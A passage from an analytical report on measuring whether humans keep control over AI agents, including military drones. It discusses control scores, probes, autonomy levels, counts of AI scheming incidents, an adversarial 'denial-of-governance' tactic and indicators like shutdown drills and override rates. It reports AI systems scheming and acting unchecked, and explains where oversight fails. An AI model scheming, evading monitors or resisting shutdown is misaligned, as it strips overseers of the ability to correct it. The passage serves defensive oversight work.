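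The rule could also stop a mission that was going well. Once a drone had used more than 40 percent of its allowance on actions that its commander wanted, the score would fall below 0.6 and the software would freeze the rest of the allowance. The dashboard's separate warning for an allowance below 0.3 would therefore probably never sound. A limit on irreversible actions is a sensible safeguard, but it would work better if it were separate from the score.

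Another weakness is that the score falls whenever the operator and the agents disagree, whoever is right. If the commander had also believed the false data, the gap in confidence would have stayed small and the score high. In the fuel-tanker case, the commander sees "Launcher, 85%" and believes it, so the belief measure would be close to perfect. A drone that correctly doubted its commander would lower the score, and the prescribed remedy would erase the drone's correct belief.

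Sahoo's proposal for "control probes" may be more useful than the score. The governing software sends an agent small, harmless corrections that look like routine orders, such as turning a secondary sensor slightly, and checks that it complies. If a drone ignored these, its operators could discover the problem before anyone needed to give it an urgent order. In a nested system, probes could start at the top and show whether a correction reaches the last agent in the chain.

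### Levels of autonomy

At the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, consider what happens to the people. They describe five levels of autonomy and the effect of each on human judgement:

1. Assistive systems gather data, and people still decide directly, though they may become overconfident in the output.
2. Advisory systems rank options, which shapes what people see before they start to deliberate.
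3. Supervisory autonomy lets software carry out limited tasks while people watch, often passively.
4. Conditional autonomy lets it choose and act within a set mission, and people exercise authority mainly by designing and authorising it.
5. High autonomy removes human judgement from the moment of action.

Unlike IST's list, the levels cover a person's slide from deciding to watching, which can happen while the model behaves perfectly. Annett and Giordano add that risk grows when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. However, they give no measurements, so an army could use the levels to describe a system but not to find out whether its operators had stopped thinking. A nested system may also be at several levels at once, as DiNapoli's driver is in one loop and on another.

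Annett and Giordano describe a loop in which commanders judge an operation's results using the same data systems that recommended it. If the software counts a burning vehicle as a destroyed launcher, its recorded success rate rises whether or not the vehicle was a launcher. An indicator of human control therefore needs some evidence from outside the system.

### Counting incidents

The Loss of Control Observatory uses outside evidence in the form of complaints from users. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs it with money from the AI Security Institute, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) explains the method. Software searches X for posts that link to a conversation with an AI system or include a screenshot of one. It scores each post out of 9 for evidence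 of scheming or related behaviour, counts those that score 5 or more, and removes duplicates.

A review of more than 183,000 transcripts found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count grew 4.9-fold, while the number of posts discussing scheming grew only 1.7-fold, so greater interest probably does not explain the whole increase. Greater use of agents might explain it, because if people were using agents five times as much by March, the number of incidents per use would not have risen.

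The count then rose from 158 in June to 306 in July, bringing the 2026 total to 1,664, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). News of the attack on Hugging Face in July may have prompted some users to post about behaviour they would have ignored in June. The figures are good evidence that such incidents happen outside laboratories, but much weaker evidence of how quickly the danger is growing.

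Totals also depend heavily on who is counting. The AI Incident Database, which draws largely on news reports, added 148 entries for May, June and July combined (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). That is fewer than half of the Observatory's count for July alone. MIT researchers use language models to sort the database's reports, and they compared eight models with two expert reviewers for *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT, 2026). Such checks are essential because the effect of switching models could otherwise be mistaken for a real change in incidents.

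The Observatory's main advantage is speed. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that EU rules give companies two to 15 days to report a serious incident, whereas an emergency team may need to know within hours or minutes. But like the Reddit counts, the Observatory misses failures that users did not notice, and it will rarely cover classified systems.

### From a warning to a response

A warning is useful only if somebody has to act on it. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. IST's scale does not provide one, because it attaches no required action to any level, so a government could move from Level 2 to Level 3 without changing anything. Sahoo's score is better in this respect because every range has a consequence.

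Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. Developers would write rules for escalating an alert and practise them regularly, and governments would consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. Preparation also has to cover cases where an AI system is already outside human control. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do then, and proposes a framework for containing the system while limiting the damage to society.

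Exercises can show whether any of this works. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play the senior officials who advise a US president on national security, and must recommend a response to an AI crisis. Organisers could measure how long each group takes to decide, as in the European exercises.

### Seven structural indicators

The more direct approach is to measure whether people can still intervene. The seven indicators below follow from the five steps of intervention, the simple models and the failures described earlier. An organisation could measure each of them regardless of its AI systems' goals.

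| Indicator | How to measure it | Does anyone publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Time left to intervene, against time needed | Plant a fault in a drill, time each of the five steps, and compare the total with the time until harm becomes irreversible | No regular figures. OpenAI has published a target for handling alerts, and investigators reconstruct times after accidents |
| Share of actions reviewed | From logs, divide the actions that a person examined before they took effect by all actions, with a separate figure for irreversible ones | Partly: Anthropic has released figures on approvals and on sessions without permission checks |
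| Rate and success of overrides | Count how often people reject or stop an action, then plant known errors and record how many they catch in time | Partly: Anthropic has published interruption rates and one test with planted commands. No armed force does so |
| Layers between person and action | Trace each action back to the last person who could examine the evidence, and count the hand-overs | No regular figures, only descriptions of particular designs |
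| Ability to reconstruct a decision | Give outside investigators the logs of randomly chosen decisions, and record how many they can explain and how long it takes | No. Reports on single incidents are the nearest equivalent |
| Success of shutdown drills | Order a stop without warning, then record how long it takes, what keeps running and what restarts | No. Published experiments test single models, not whole organisations |
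| Ability to work without the system | Switch it off for a day and compare output, errors and backlog with a normal day | No regular figures. Accidental outages give occasional glimpses |

Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and cover only its own products, mainly a coding agent. The right-hand column is almost empty for military systems.

Several of these indicators would have changed before the accidents described earlier. A shutdown drill at Knight Capital would probably have revealed that the firm had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty router. Counting hand-overs would have shown that AI had been used twice between the intercepts and the readers of the false report about the Chinese ship. None of the indicators would have helped much with Robodebt, where officials understood the scheme and could have stopped it. Indicators cannot replace the courts, auditors and opposition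 politicians needed when officials lack the will to act.

### How to read them

A falling override rate can mean that the software has improved or that reviewers are missing more of its errors. Suppose software produces 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers catch and override 60, a rate of 6 percent. A year later they override only 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percent. The software may now make only 20 errors, of which reviewers still catch 60 percent and miss eight. Or it may still make 100 errors, of which reviewers, having grown used to approving, catch only 12 and miss 88. The logs look the same in both cases. Planting errors would show which case holds, because reviewers would catch 60 percent of them in the first and 12 percent in the second.

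A single failed shutdown drill is valuable evidence, but a short run of successes should count for little, even if managers might find it reassuring. An organisation whose shutdowns fail 14 percent of the time still has about a 5 percent chance of passing 20 drills in a row. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate with the same confidence would take about 300 successes in a row, and no headquarters will run that many full shutdowns.

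An organisation should report the share of cases in which operators are too late to intervene, because these are the cases that matter and an average can hide them. If operators have ten minutes to spare in most cases but are two minutes late in one out of twenty, the average margin is still comfortable. Layers should be counted from the last person able to examine the evidence, because a chain of five systems with an analyst in the middle who can see the original images may be safer than a chain of two without one.

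Sahoo's rule of taking the lowest value would suit these indicators better than adding them up, because a perfect stop button does not make up for a staff that cannot work once someone has pressed it. But any single score would require agreement on how many late interventions are as bad as one failed drill, and there is no basis for that agreement yet. It would be more honest to report each indicator separately, with its own limit.

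### Acting on alarms that are mostly false

Indicators of rare events produce many false alarms, but an alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. If pausing a test costs $50,000 and reliably prevents a break-in that would cost $10 million, a company should pause when more than one in 200 such alerts is real. A commander of air defences under attack needs a much more reliable alarm before pausing them, because a pause may lead to deaths.

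Each false alarm also makes people less likely to respond to the next one. An enemy could exploit this with a tactic Sahoo calls "denial-of-governance", feeding in odd data to lower the control score and make the drones cautious without attacking them directly. Randomly varying the thresholds might help, but it would make it harder for a commander to predict when the drones would hold back.

Disagreement about what an incident means can also make an alarm look false. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers, many of whom saw the summer's events as a crisis of alignment. Structural indicators help here because people can agree that nobody stopped the agents for ten weeks even if they disagree about why the agents acted as they did.

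### Indicators that move too late

Some indicators change only after the point of no return. One example is measurable harm, which appears in Level 4 of IST's scale. Incident counts may fall as control deteriorates. If the true number of incidents doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 while the share that users notice drops from 30 to 10 percent, the reported number falls from 300 to 200, and an observatory would record an improvement. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. If so, flat or falling counts should be treated with suspicion.

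Dependence on an AI system is especially likely to be noticed late, because work continues normally until the system fails. A warning has to come early enough to leave time for recovery. Suppose all the planners at a headquarters can work by hand at first, and the headquarters needs at least 40 percent of them to be able to. Each year, a fifth of those who still can lose the skill or leave. The share falls to 80 percent after one year, 64 after two, 51 after three and 41 after four. If training replacements takes two years, the headquarters must start at about the end of the second year, so the alarm has to be set at about 64 percent rather than 40.

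The same reasoning applies to the other indicators. A company that needs six months to rebuild its logging should track how fast the share of its agents' decisions that investigators can explain is falling. It should start rebuilding at least six months before it expects investigators to be unable to explain those decisions.

### Measuring what armies keep secret

Armed forces have good reasons to hide some of these figures. An enemy who knew that a commander needed four minutes to override an air-defence system would try to complete an attack in less time. But secrecy also hides embarrassing results, and outsiders cannot tell which reason applies. AI companies also withhold information for commercial and legal reasons. The Observatory has called on them to monitor and disclose serious incidents, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026).

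Sahoo proposes a compromise called "classified-but-not-secret" accountability. The technical details would stay classified, but civilian overseers would learn that an incident had happened, who was responsible and what had changed as a result. Governments would also publish combined statistics on the quality of control. This is sensible, but combined figures can hide the cases that matter most. If 95 of 100 systems pass their shutdown drills, the five failures might be obscure logistics tools or the systems closest to firing a weapon. Separate totals for systems that can cause irreversible harm would reveal more without naming any of them.

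Someone outside the chain of command would also have to do the measuring. A unit that runs its own drills can choose an easy day, and a contractor that grades its own software could lose its contract if it reports failures. Inspectors with security clearance could plant the errors and give the stop orders themselves, then report to a legislative committee. A public list could give only the date of the last unannounced drill for each broad class of system and whether the drill succeeded. Citizens could then see whether anyone had tried to switch the systems off, while an enemy would learn very little.
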